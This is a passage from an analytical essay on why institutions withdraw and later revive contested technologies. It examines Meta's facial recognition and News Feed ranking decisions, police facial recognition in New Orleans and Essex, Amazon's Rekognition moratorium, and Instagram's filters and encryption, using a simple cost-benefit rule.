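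Military usefulness explains the programme's survival at least as well. In *Daniel Klaidman's Revelations*, Zenko quotes an account of how the CIA's drone operations fascinated Obama's advisers from the start. Obama cited letters in which Osama bin Laden complained about air strikes. The government also had few alternatives it liked. MERIP quotes Jack Goldsmith, a law professor and former Justice Department official, as arguing that the lack of a workable detention policy gave officials "a heightened incentive to kill people".

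The strikes also carried little political risk at home. They endangered almost no American lives, and in a May 2015 Pew Research Center poll that Schulman cites, 58% of US adults approved of them. Congress rarely objected in public. Before 2010, the number of strikes was already climbing, although the government had hardly defended them in public. The strikes were useful and politically safe even then, so these two factors explain the programme's growth, and probably much of its persistence, better than the precision argument does.

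The United States reduced its drone strikes even though it had publicly defended them. According to the data in *Double Standards*, it carried out about five strikes a month in Pakistan before Obama's 2013 speech and two a month afterwards. Biden later scaled back counterterrorism operations in most places without announcing it. He did not have to retract anything Brennan had said, because a president can believe that drones are the most humane way to kill terrorists and still decide that there is less need to kill them.

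## Facial recognition: when one reason is replaced by another

In November 2021, Facebook shut down the facial recognition system that identified people in users' photos but continued to defend the technology, much as Biden cut back drone strikes without rejecting the reasons given for them. Three years later, the company was using facial recognition again and giving different reasons for it.

### Photo tagging, 2010 to 2021

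Facebook announced its facial recognition system in December 2010. The software compared faces in new photos with faces that users had already tagged, then suggested names. Facebook justified the launch on grounds of convenience. Users had complained that tagging photos "can be a chore", according to a company blog post (quoted in Sewell, *Facebook facial recognition software suggests photo tags*, 2010). *Facebook looks to automate photo tagging* (AFP, 2010) quotes a Facebook engineer who gave the example of a cousin's wedding, after which nobody would have to type the bride's name 64 times. The suggestions were on unless a user switched them off.

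Convenience is a practical reason, and Kreps and colleagues found that audiences judge leaders more harshly for abandoning a moral one. Facebook therefore probably risked little backlash from the start if it reversed its decision. Its legal problems were more serious. EPIC complained to the FTC in 2011, Illinois users sued in 2015, and in 2019 Facebook changed the default so that people had to opt in.

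Jerome Pesenti announced the shutdown in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* on 2 November 2021. He was vice-president for artificial intelligence at Meta, the name Facebook's parent company had taken the week before. Pesenti said Facebook would delete more than a billion face templates, the digital records it used to identify people. More than a third of Facebook's daily users, about 640 million people, had opted in, according to *Facebook to shut down face-recognition system, delete data* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2021).

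Techdirt's *Surprising, But Important* took the same figure as a sign that many users were uncomfortable with the tool, since most had not opted in. The figure doesn't reliably support either reading, because many people never look at their settings, and some who opted in may hardly have used the feature.

Much of Pesenti's announcement defended facial recognition. His main example was software that describes photos to blind and visually impaired users, which would no longer be able to identify their friends in pictures. He called this feature valuable, though by his own figures it had named people in only about 4% of photos. He mentioned tag suggestions, the original purpose, in passing. He said Meta had to weigh such benefits against "growing societal concerns" while regulators had yet to set clear rules.

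In the post announcing the withdrawal, he also described the conditions for a return. He listed uses that Meta still favoured, including unlocking a device, recovering a locked account and preventing fraud and impersonation. He said Meta would keep exploring facial recognition that ran on people's own devices, and would "continue to be public about intended use".

### Why Facebook shut the system down

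The strongest alternative to Pesenti's explanation is that Facebook was responding to biometric privacy law. Illinois requires companies to get people's consent before collecting data on the shape of their faces, and lets individuals sue. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle the 2015 lawsuit. By November 2021 that money was a sunk cost, so only the risk of further claims could give a rational company a reason to stop. Asking users to opt in had reduced that risk but probably hadn't removed it, because the software still had to examine the other faces in a photo to find the people who had agreed.

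Texas sued Meta in 2022, after the shutdown, and Meta settled for $1.4 billion in July 2024, according to Axios' *Meta's new facial recognition helps recover accounts, spot fake ads* (2024). The lawsuit itself can't have caused the shutdown, though Meta's lawyers may well have seen it coming. The shutdown could stop the potential bill from growing, but it couldn't undo past collection.

O'Brien and Ortutay mention several other pressures. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion, partly over its face-scanning practices, and Facebook promised to give people clear notice before using facial recognition on their photos. In autumn 2021 the company was in a public relations crisis because the whistleblower Frances Haugen had leaked documents showing that it knew about harms its products caused. Many of its computer vision researchers had also moved to augmented reality. Techdirt disagrees that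 Facebook had to act, and argues that facial recognition was far down its list of regulatory troubles.

Meta's choice of what to keep is better evidence of its motives than what it said. It deleted the templates but kept DeepFace, the software behind them, according to a New York Times report that Techdirt quotes. This fits the legal explanation well, because stored face data creates most of the liability under biometric privacy law and unused software creates little. It does not rule out other motives, since a company that mainly wanted good publicity and a way to return to facial recognition would have made the same choice.

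In the rule H > V + R, the threat of lawsuits lowers V, because a product that attracts billion-dollar claims is worth less to its owner. Pesenti also kept R, the reversal cost, low by not disowning anything. The case therefore can't show whether a large reversal cost would have kept the system running, but it does show that a company can easily avoid one.

### The return, and what counts as a replacement reason

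Meta began testing facial recognition again in October 2024, three months after the Texas settlement. Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams and Help Restore Access* (2024) describes two uses. When Meta suspects that an advert showing a celebrity is a scam, it compares the face with the celebrity's profile pictures, and blocks the advert if the face matches and the advert is a scam. People locked out of their accounts can upload a video selfie, which Meta compares with their profile pictures. Meta says it deletes the face data from each comparison immediately, whether or not the faces match.

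Meta extended both uses to the UK, the European Union and South Korea in 2025. It said that by September the system covered nearly 500,000 public figures, and that user reports of celebrity scam adverts, as a share of advert views, had fallen by 22% in the first half of the year. Meta had introduced several measures against these adverts, so the whole fall can't be attributed to facial recognition. Meta also reported a more direct test of the technology, in which it more than doubled the number of these adverts that Meta's systems caught.

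Fraud prevention was a replacement reason, a justification offered for a technology after the first has failed or been dropped. Pesenti had already named fraud, impersonation and locked accounts three years earlier. Meta could restart facial recognition without contradicting either its reason for launching it or its explanation for shutting it down.

Function creep is a related idea, but it concerns what a system does, not how its owner defends it. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity. That is, people put an old system to new uses so gradually that nobody debates the change.

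A system's use and the reason given for it can change independently. When Pesenti defended photo recognition mainly as an aid to blind people, the reason had changed but the system was doing what it had done for years. If Facebook had quietly passed its tagging templates to the police while still citing wedding photos as the reason for having them, that would have been function creep without a new reason. The scam checks involved both a new use and a new reason, but they fit Koops's definition of function creep poorly because Meta announced them and had deleted the old templates.

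An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, argues that function creep should not be treated as an exception. Algorithmic systems, it argues, are made to be repurposed, so people should expect new uses from the start. If so, deleting data while keeping the software removes only part of the risk. The objection is weaker when a new reason replaces the old one, because someone has to state the new reason in public, where critics can answer it.

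### Name Tag

Meta's plan for facial recognition in its smart glasses went much further than checking adverts. The company had considered the technology for the first version in 2021 but dropped the idea because of technical difficulties and ethical questions, according to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* (2026). In February 2026 the New York Times reported, based on internal documents, that Meta was working on a feature called Name Tag, which would tell wearers who they were looking at.

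One Meta memo, dated May 2025, acknowledged "safety and privacy risks" and proposed launching in a "dynamic political environment", when civil society groups that might attack Meta would be busy with other concerns. The Independent's *Meta plans to add facial recognition software to its glasses* quotes the memo and Meta's reply that it was still thinking through its options and would take a thoughtful approach "if and before we roll anything out". Meta did not dispute the memo's wording in that reply.

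The same document described a plan to release the product first to people attending a conference for the blind, and then to the general public. Meta did not do this in 2025, according to a passage of the Times report that Siegler quotes. In announcing the shutdown, Pesenti had also used blind users as the main example of who would lose by it. Recognising an approaching friend would help someone who can't see, so the plan may have been sincere. It would also have introduced a contentious product to its most sympathetic audience first. The memo's remarks about critics show that Meta considered opposition when planning the launch date, but it would be a guess to say that it chose the conference for the same reason.

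In April, more than 70 advocacy groups, including the ACLU and EPIC, demanded that Meta scrap Name Tag. On 4 June, Mehrotra and Cameron (2026) reported in the WIRED magazine article *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* that much of Name Tag was already on people's phones. WIRED had analysed the app that wearers need for key features of the glasses, which people had downloaded more than 50 million times.

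Core parts of the system had been in the app since January. One AI model detected faces, another cropped them and a third turned them into biometric signatures, which the app would compare with a database on the phone. It would save unrecognised faces in a folder marked "pending". Two outside researchers reproduced key parts of the analysis. WIRED also found that the May version gave the feature a friendlier name, Connections, and invited users to "remember the people you met". Remembering people would have been a third reason for recognising faces, after convenience and fighting fraud.

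Meta disputed the story but did not specifically deny that the code was there. Andy Stone, its vice-president of communications, said "the feature does not exist", and Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, called the reporting "absolutely dishonest". WIRED had never reported that the feature was running. Both sides could be literally right, since code that no user can switch on is not a feature in the ordinary sense, but Stone's answer did not explain why the code was there.

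The next day Meta released a version of the app with nearly all of the code removed. It denied that the timing had anything to do with the report (Constantin, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, 2026). Stone described the work as purely exploratory and said the company had made no final decision (Ars Technica, *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code*, 2026). The one-day gap suggests that the report prompted the removal, but Meta may already have been preparing the update, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

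Meta lost little by deleting code that nobody was using, and it had never launched the product, so it had no earlier reasons for a launch to contradict. But the code fit badly with Meta's promises of 2021. Pesenti had described a move away from "broad identification" towards narrow checks that people chose for themselves, and identifying strangers through a pair of glasses is very broad. He had also promised that Meta would be public about intended uses, yet it put the code on phones without telling their owners.

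Those promises evidently did not stop Meta from building Name Tag. They may have made its discovery more embarrassing, since both WIRED and The Independent reminded readers of the 2021 shutdown. But the groups named as critics would have opposed face-scanning glasses even if Facebook had never used facial recognition on photos, so the broken promises don't explain most of the opposition.

### New Orleans bans a tool and takes it back

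Police forces usually give a more serious reason for using facial recognition than Facebook did, saying that it catches violent criminals. New Orleans' city council banned it anyway in December 2020, by six votes to one. A month earlier The Lens, a local news site, had revealed that detectives were using it through state and federal agencies, though the city had for years denied using it.

The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* reports that supporters of the ban pointed to the software's higher error rates for Black people and to the lack of any oversight. Police superintendent Shaun Ferguson said he had not known his officers had access to facial recognition, but he defended it as "a tool in the toolbox", no more prone to error than an eyewitness. Some council members wanted a ban at least until the city had a proper policy or the technology became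 more reliable. Activist Marvin Arnold thought that waiting for a fix missed the point, because the bias came from deeper inequalities.

The ban therefore left the police's reason intact, and some of its own supporters had described it as temporary. By 2022, homicide reports over two years were 67% higher than in the previous two, according to Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022). Ferguson called for the ban's repeal. In July the council voted 4–2 to let police request facial recognition when investigating violent crimes (POLICE Magazine, 2022). Mayor LaToya Cantrell welcomed the return of a "force multiplying tool" in a City of New Orleans statement.

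Ferguson used much the same argument in 2022 as in 2020, and nobody needed to replace it. The rise in crime made the argument more persuasive but did not answer the objection about bias. Reuters also mentions increased lobbying by developers, and Virginia was lifting its own ban after only a year, so the police's argument was not the only influence.

The council did add safeguards in August. It dropped the main one, a judge's approval for each request, after judges said they first needed to understand the technology better (The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022)).

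Later events were closer to function creep. The 2022 rules allowed limited use in investigations and prohibited facial recognition as a "surveillance tool". That year Project NOLA, a non-profit run by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, added live facial recognition to its private camera network. About 200 cameras now scan passers-by for roughly 250 people on its watchlists, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). Police officers received alerts on matches. Lagarde says he was open about this from the start, but many people were surprised when the Washington Post described the arrangement in May 2025.

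Anne Kirkpatrick, the new police superintendent, had paused the alerts in April because they might break city law. She did not object to live facial recognition itself and wanted the city to run its own system. The sponsor of a proposal to loosen the rules withdrew it in August, citing a need for "further study on impacts" (Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025)).

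The pause may not have been complete. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) draws on emails that an activist obtained through records requests. They show officers still sending photos to Lagarde in November 2025 so that he could find suspects. In one email, Lagarde told a detective that he had reactivated her account. The police dismissed a complaint about such requests, saying they did not count as "use" of facial recognition. Stanley works for the ACLU, which opposes the programme. The emails are stronger evidence for the November requests than for his inference that the programme was still running in April 2026, because the records end in November.

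### A pause in Essex

Essex Police, a force in south-east England, stopped using live facial recognition because a study found racial bias in the software. It last deployed its camera vans on 26 August 2025, after University of Cambridge researchers had tested them with 188 actors, some of whose faces were on a watchlist. The system recognised about half of the people on the list. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that the system was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others, so a wanted person who was Black had a greater chance of being caught.

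Mistaken matches were very rare, but four of the six people misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of the sample. If everyone in the sample had been equally likely to be misidentified, the chance of four or more of the six being Black would have been about 4%. This suggests bias, but six errors are too few to estimate its size well.

In a separate test by the National Physical Laboratory, a UK government research centre, the software recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, and the laboratory found the differences between groups statistically insignificant, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Essex Police cited the second of its two commissioned studies as showing no statistically relevant bias. But the difference between Black and white men ran in the same direction as the Cambridge result, so it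 may still be real.

The force revised its procedures and resumed deployments in April 2026. Corsight, which supplies the algorithm, later announced 57 arrests and no false matches in scans of 353,000 faces (Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*). The main Cambridge finding was that rates of correct matches were unequal, which those figures do not measure.

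Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* describes how the force had relied on weak evidence of fairness before the pause, including tests of other companies' algorithms. But Essex never withdrew its claim that the cameras help catch wanted criminals. Admitting a possible flaw in the software let the force stop using the cameras without giving up its general case for the technology, and once it considered the flaw dealt with, it had little left to explain. It also had encouragement from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, which had announced plans in January to increase the number of camera vans from 10 to 50.

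### Amazon's moratorium

In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition software. IBM and Microsoft also ended or paused sales to police that month. Amazon said it hoped the year would give Congress time to pass suitable rules. It still let organisations use Rekognition to look for missing children and trafficking victims. Like Pesenti a year later, Amazon blamed the lack of regulation and kept defending the technology.

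Amazon did not publish its revenue from police customers, but it was probably trivial for a company with $386 billion in sales that year. With V so small, almost any concern about harm or reputation would have justified stopping. The moratorium is therefore poor evidence that companies can easily go back on their reasons when a lot of money is at stake. Facebook's shutdown is a somewhat better test because hundreds of millions of people had opted in, though tagging photos may not have earned much either.

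When the first year of Amazon's moratorium on selling Rekognition to the police ended, Congress had not passed a law regulating facial recognition, and Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely. The company could still have made its original case for Rekognition, but it had little to gain from resuming sales to the police and could expect protests if it did.

### Whether these withdrawals are easier to undo

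Facebook resumed facial recognition after about three years, New Orleans after 19 months and Essex after about seven. In each case, the technology's supporters never gave up their reason for it. In Tampa, Florida, by contrast, the reason itself failed. Police there tried live facial recognition in 2001, when companies were promising that it would stop the next terrorist attack. Police logs that the ACLU obtained showed many errors and not one person identified from the database. Stanley reports that the episode helped to discredit the technology and that, apart from three small jurisdictions, he knows of no attempt to introduce live facial recognition in American cities until Project NOLA's.

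The comparison supports the idea that a withdrawal is easier to undo when the original reason for the launch survives, but another explanation fits almost as well. Reasons tend to survive when the technology works, and technology that works is more attractive to bring back, whatever reasons were given for it. Tampa's software was bad, and two decades of improvement alone could explain the later revival. Amazon's case shows that a surviving reason is not enough to bring a product back.

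Leaving the reason intact keeps R low, which makes withdrawal more likely, but it also makes the withdrawal easier to reverse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has withdrawn a product that does 70 units of harm, and that the product's value recovers to 80 once the lawsuits over it end. Bringing it back would yield a net gain of 10, minus whatever the company loses by contradicting its own withdrawal. That loss might be 2 if the company had only cited uncertain rules, and 15 if it had called the product a mistake, so it would bring the product back only in the first case. Critics who insist that a company admit its mistake may therefore get fewer withdrawals, but those withdrawals should last longer.

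## Social media features: when the stated reason becomes the company's yardstick

Meta ended photo tagging in 2021 while still defending facial recognition. In 2018, when the company was still called Facebook, it publicly gave a reason for reordering its News Feed. It also named an internal score after that reason, and executives later used the score to decide which fixes to allow.

### The promise of January 2018

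In January 2018, Facebook had more than two billion monthly users and was facing heavy criticism over Russian propaganda, misleading news and addictive design. Zuckerberg responded by changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions", according to Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). Users would see more from friends and family and less from publishers and brands.

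Zuckerberg said research had found that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being than interacting with other people. He presented the change as a sacrifice, predicting that people would spend less time on Facebook. The public reason was not purely moral, though, because he also expected the change to help the business in the long run.

Facebook then needed a way to tell whether an interaction was meaningful, so it built a points system and called the result MSI, short for meaningful social interactions. Hagey and Horwitz describe the system from internal documents.

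| User's response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook multiplied these points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. None of the reported values depended on whether a comment was kind.

One BuzzFeed post, a list of things white people supposedly say, drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant and nobody added text to a share, the post earned 545,000 points before any multipliers, the same as a post with 545,000 likes and no comments or shares.

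### What staff found

Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook about that post in autumn 2018. He wrote that the new ranking did not reward meaningful interactions and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year, so he had an interest in blaming the algorithm. But Facebook's own data scientists took up his complaint and concluded that the weight given to reshares made angry voices louder, and that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshared posts.

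Two Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that political parties were adapting too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the change. In Spain, a digital security firm found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics had risen 43% in 15 months. That figure is weaker evidence because the period began with clashes over Catalan independence, which would have made people angrier under any ranking system.

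The change did some good. One internal memo recorded that posts from close connections were more trustworthy, and that users found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But according to Hagey and Horwitz, the emphasis on comments and reshares outweighed these benefits. In repeated surveys in summer 2018, many users told Facebook that their feeds had got worse.

The data scientists traced much of the trouble to a component called downstream MSI, which promoted a post if the algorithm predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In early tests, weakening this component for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

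Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the fix to other subjects. In an April 2020 memo, she told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing it but did not think the company could "go broad". She added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

### From a promise to a test

In the 1990s, Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of technology, described how promises turn into requirements. Someone claims that a technology could do something valuable. Once others accept the claim, they put it on their agendas, assign money and staff to it, and break it down into specifications. By then the promise has become a requirement, and anyone who isn't working towards it has to explain why.

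Van Lente studied technologies that were still under development, such as industrial membranes, so the promises in his cases pushed people to build something. At Facebook, a similar process affected which repairs the company would make to something it had already built:

1. Zuckerberg told the public that Facebook would promote meaningful social interactions for the sake of people's well-being.
2. Staff could not observe meaning directly, so they counted comments, reactions and reshares.
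3. Product teams received the goal of increasing these interactions.
4. When someone proposed a fix, executives asked what it would do to the score.

A company can reject a fix in a private meeting because it would lower a score, even if the public has forgotten the original speech. This process involves no embarrassment, unlike rhetorical entrapment, which needs critics who can point out a contradiction.

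The second step did the most damage, because the MSI score can fall when well-being improves. For example, Zuckerberg's stated reason would support a fix that removed 40 million hostile comments and added 10 million friendly ones, but at 30 points a comment, that fix would lower MSI by 900 million points.

Unlike the rule H > V + R, the test in Stepanov's memo also does not weigh the harm avoided against the losses. Suppose a "material" loss means a fall in MSI of more than 1%. A fix that lowers MSI by 2% then fails the test whether it avoids 40 units of harm or 400. A fixed limit on losses can therefore keep a feature in place even when H is far greater than V + R, whereas an ordinary reversal cost changes the outcome only in close cases.

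Facebook may not have applied the test that rigidly. The memo gives one subordinate's account of a meeting, and Zuckerberg may have weighed the harm before answering. The company had already made the change for civic and health posts and was making changes in a few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, so it sometimes treated the danger as a reason for an exception.

### The case for engagement

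The documents also support a simpler explanation, that Facebook protected the score because it measured something the business needed. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. People had been writing fewer original posts for years, and nothing Facebook tried had stopped that decline. Staff feared that users might eventually leave altogether. One employee said in an internal training video that the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

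By this measure, the change worked. Tests in August 2018 showed that people were spending less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the fall in comments had slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. Hagey and Horwitz write that he resisted some later fixes because he worried about engagement. If so, the loss of MSI belongs in V, the value lost along with the product, and Facebook would have refused the wider fix even if it had launched the change without mentioning well-being.

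The fall in time spent is some evidence that the stated reason influenced the company. *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’* (Lee, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg, in a deposition shown to a New Mexico jury in March 2026, said time spent had been a major goal but that the company had focused on other measures since sometime in 2017. A company that cared only about viewing time would not have chosen meaningful social interactions (MSI) as its measure. But a company that feared losing users might well have accepted less viewing time in exchange for more conversation, so the fall is also consistent with the engagement explanation.

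In August 2021, Facebook announced wider tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. It was being criticised over how people had used the platform to organise the protests that led to the attack on the US Capitol that January. A spokesperson defended the 2018 algorithm change, repeating that it was meant to encourage conversations between family and friends, and described the new tests as "consistent with this goal", according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*.

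Facebook could have said the same thing in April 2020. Weakening the boost for long chains of reshares between strangers fits a promise about friends and family well, so fear of contradicting that promise can't explain why Zuckerberg rejected the wider fix. R was probably close to zero.

Commercial interest is the best explanation for the refusal. The stated reason may still have contributed by giving the score its name. Arguing for fewer "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) is harder than arguing for fewer comments, and staff may have treated a fall in MSI as bad for users without checking. This effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

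Facebook may also have given different audiences different reasons. Brad Parscale, who ran digital strategy for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, attended a meeting between Republican leaders and Facebook executives in June 2018. By his account, Facebook told the Republicans the change was meant to counter misinformation. If he is right, the later findings about reshares undermined that reason as well.

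### Instagram's cosmetic surgery filters

Facebook, which also owned Instagram, judged a restriction on the app's filters by a principle, free expression, instead of a score. Instagram had temporarily banned filters that mimicked the effects of cosmetic surgery. In 2019 executives discussed lifting the ban, according to emails shown to a Los Angeles court in February 2026. The Star's *Instagram chief defends youth mental health decisions at trial* (2026) reports that Instagram's policy, communications and well-being teams wanted to keep the ban while they gathered more data on possible harm to teenage girls. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, warned that if the company lifted the ban, people would rightly accuse it of "putting growth over responsibility".

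Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, preferred to allow the filters but stop recommending them. Mark Lanier, a lawyer for a young woman suing Meta, told the court that all 18 outside experts the company had consulted raised concerns (Education Week, 2026). An expert could raise concerns without recommending a ban, so the 18 may have disagreed about what to do.

Zuckerberg made the final decision. A lawsuit by a group of US states alleges that he cancelled a meeting about the filters in April 2020, vetoed a ban and dismissed the concerns as "paternalistic" (Fortune, 2023). Hinchliffe (2026) recounts in *Are Instagram beauty filters harming teen girls?* that one employee, a mother of two, wrote to him that she would support his decision but did not think it was "the right call".

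Zuckerberg defended the decision before the Los Angeles jury on 18 February 2026, saying the company had allowed the filters to support free expression but that "we shouldn't create them ourselves or recommend them" (CBS News' *Mark Zuckerberg questioned on Meta's under-13 users and usage goals*). In the deposition for New Mexico, he said he had not found clear evidence of harm in the examples people gave him. Mosseri told the Los Angeles court that Instagram tried to be as safe as possible while censoring "as little as possible" (PBS's *Instagram chief says he does not believe people can get clinically addicted*).

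Zuckerberg's two arguments, weak evidence and free expression, affect different parts of the rule. Weak evidence lowers H, the harm he counted. If he thought the filters did almost no harm, he would have lifted the ban even without caring about free expression. But his belief in free expression may have influenced how much evidence he demanded. His staff wanted to keep the ban until they knew more, while he wanted clear evidence of harm before restricting anyone, so the same thin evidence led them to opposite conclusions.

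He had long spoken publicly about free expression, and had devoted a speech to it at Georgetown University in October 2019. The timing doesn't show that the speech affected the decision about filters. Free expression was also a general principle rather than a reason for launching this particular feature, so the case only loosely tests the claim about launch justifications.

Zuckerberg's lawyers could have had a legal reason to talk about expression. Section 230, a provision of US law, shields internet companies from responsibility for what other people post, so a company in court benefits from describing a feature as its users' speech. Platformer's *The infinite scroll goes on trial* reports that Zuckerberg made a free-expression case for platform design just as that protection was coming under pressure. But his lawyers probably didn't invent the argument for the jury, because the states'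 lawsuit had already attributed the word "paternalistic" to him in 2023, in its account of the 2020 decision.

Meta's best defence is that it neither made the filters nor recommended them. This policy should have reduced how many teenagers came across them by accident, and it was consistent with the principle that users may express themselves as they like. But teenagers who already wanted such a filter could still look for one, and they may have been most at risk. Banning the filters only for teenagers would have addressed the concern more directly without restricting adults, but the ban would have been hard to enforce because many young users lie about their age.

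### Verdicts and a settlement

In March 2026, the Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff, a 20-year-old known as Kaley. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The verdict concerned the design of the platforms as a whole, including features such as autoplay, so it doesn't show that the jurors rejected Zuckerberg's argument about filters.

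In the same month a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after concluding that it had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its services. On 6 August the judge added $567 million and ordered new safeguards for children in the state, including a limit of 90 hours' use a month, but set no deadline for them. Meta said it would appeal (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

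A third case led to a rule on the filters themselves. Four states' trial against Meta opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Eight days later, Meta agreed to pay up to about $18 billion over ten years and change its platforms for users under 18. A federal judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The agreement covers 48 states and bans cosmetic procedure filters for under-18s, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

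By then, Meta had little to lose from the filter ban. Meta (2026) said in its announcement that it already had a policy of blocking teenagers from cosmetic surgery filters, and that it would now block extreme make-up filters as well. It had also shut down every filter made by outside developers in January 2025, a closure it had announced the previous August as a change in product priorities. Some of those filters were the kind of expression that Zuckerberg had declined to restrict in 2020. The principle evidently did not stop Meta from dropping them once it wanted to spend its money elsewhere.

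Meta could settle without renouncing free expression because the ban doesn't apply to adults. It described the agreement as a way to support teenagers and empower parents. Objections to paternalism are weak when the users are children and their parents control many of the new limits. Meta also said that disabling the filters made sense whatever its competitors did, but that measures such as the overnight block would work better if everyone adopted them (Newsday's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026)).

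The settlement suggests that legal pressure can overcome a stated principle, but the size of the payment is weak evidence about the filters, since it settled claims about many features and about children's data. The settlement also left infinite scroll in place, which is much more central to Meta's business than the filters. Individuals and school districts can still sue. In late October Meta settled with a teenager during another trial over claims that its platforms had caused her mental health problems, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

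### Encryption, promised and removed

Meta dropped another of its public commitments with much less trouble. In March 2019 Zuckerberg said that private, encrypted communication was the future of the company's products. In 2023 Instagram introduced optional end-to-end encryption for direct messages, which prevents anyone outside a conversation, including Meta, from reading it. Instagram removed the option on 8 May 2026.

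Meta said it removed encryption from Instagram messages because very few people had switched it on. It directed users who wanted encryption to WhatsApp, where it is on by default (Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back*).

Sifaoui (2026), in *Built to fail*, replies that the low figure resulted from Instagram's own choices. Encryption was off by default, hard to find and available only in some regions, so few people would have used it however much they valued privacy. The Global Encryption Coalition, whose steering committee includes Mozilla, argued that low use was a reason to turn encryption on for everyone.

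This criticism is partly convincing, but optional features can succeed, as the uptake of Facebook's facial recognition showed. Low use of encryption therefore proves neither that users were indifferent nor that they wanted it and couldn't find it.

People also disagree about whether removing encryption made Instagram safer. Police and child-safety organisations have long argued that encryption hides abuse, so they could call the removal a rollback made for safety. Sifaoui cites an internal Meta analysis which projected that encrypting messages by default could reduce the company's reports of child abuse to the main US clearing house by about 65%. Privacy groups see the removal as a harm in itself because it exposes everyone's messages to Meta, and they would say the company had withdrawn a protection.

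Optional encryption was rarely used, which made it easy to remove but also limited how much removing it could help children. If 2% of messages were encrypted and reports fell in proportion, optional encryption would have reduced reports by about 1.3%, compared with 65% if every message were encrypted. The true reduction could be larger, because people with something to hide are more likely to switch encryption on.

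Meta did not cite child safety as its reason, although it had evidence that would have supported doing so. Documents from New Mexico's lawsuit show that Meta's head of content policy had privately accused Zuckerberg of "gross misstatements" about how safely the company could operate with encryption. Citing child safety might have raised awkward questions about WhatsApp, where Meta still encrypts messages by default. Low use applied only to Instagram, so citing it did not call the rest of the 2019 vision into question.

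Sifaoui mentions two other possible motives. A US law on intimate images posted without consent took full effect eleven days after the removal, and Meta had said it could use conversations with its AI tools for advertising. Sifaoui accepts that nobody has shown that the timing was deliberate. The legal explanation is also incomplete, because the law requires platforms to remove images within 48 hours of a valid request, which they can do without scanning every private message.

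### Who could resist

The three cases differ in who would have lost from a reversal, and in how much influence those people had.

| Reversal | Who stood to lose | Their power to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Applying the 2020 ranking fix to all subjects | Facebook, if engagement fell, and publishers and parties that had adapted to the ranking | Facebook's own executives made the decision |
| Keeping the ban on cosmetic surgery filters | Users who liked the filters and the people who made them | Little of their own, but Zuckerberg took their side |
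| Removing Instagram's encryption | The few users who had switched it on | They could object or move to WhatsApp |

Outsiders who depended on the News Feed had almost no say in changes to it. Topix, a local news site that relied heavily on Facebook for readers, lost 53% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, but it could not have stopped either the original change or a reversal. People's reliance on a product affects a company's decision only if they can penalize the company for ignoring them. Facebook's product teams had far more influence than the publishers because every proposed fix had to be assessed against the company's own measurements.

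The people whom the features harmed were even less involved in the decision. Teenagers who felt worse about their faces took no part in the 2019 discussions, though the well-being team spoke up for them. They gained real influence about six years later, when juries and state attorneys general took up their complaints.

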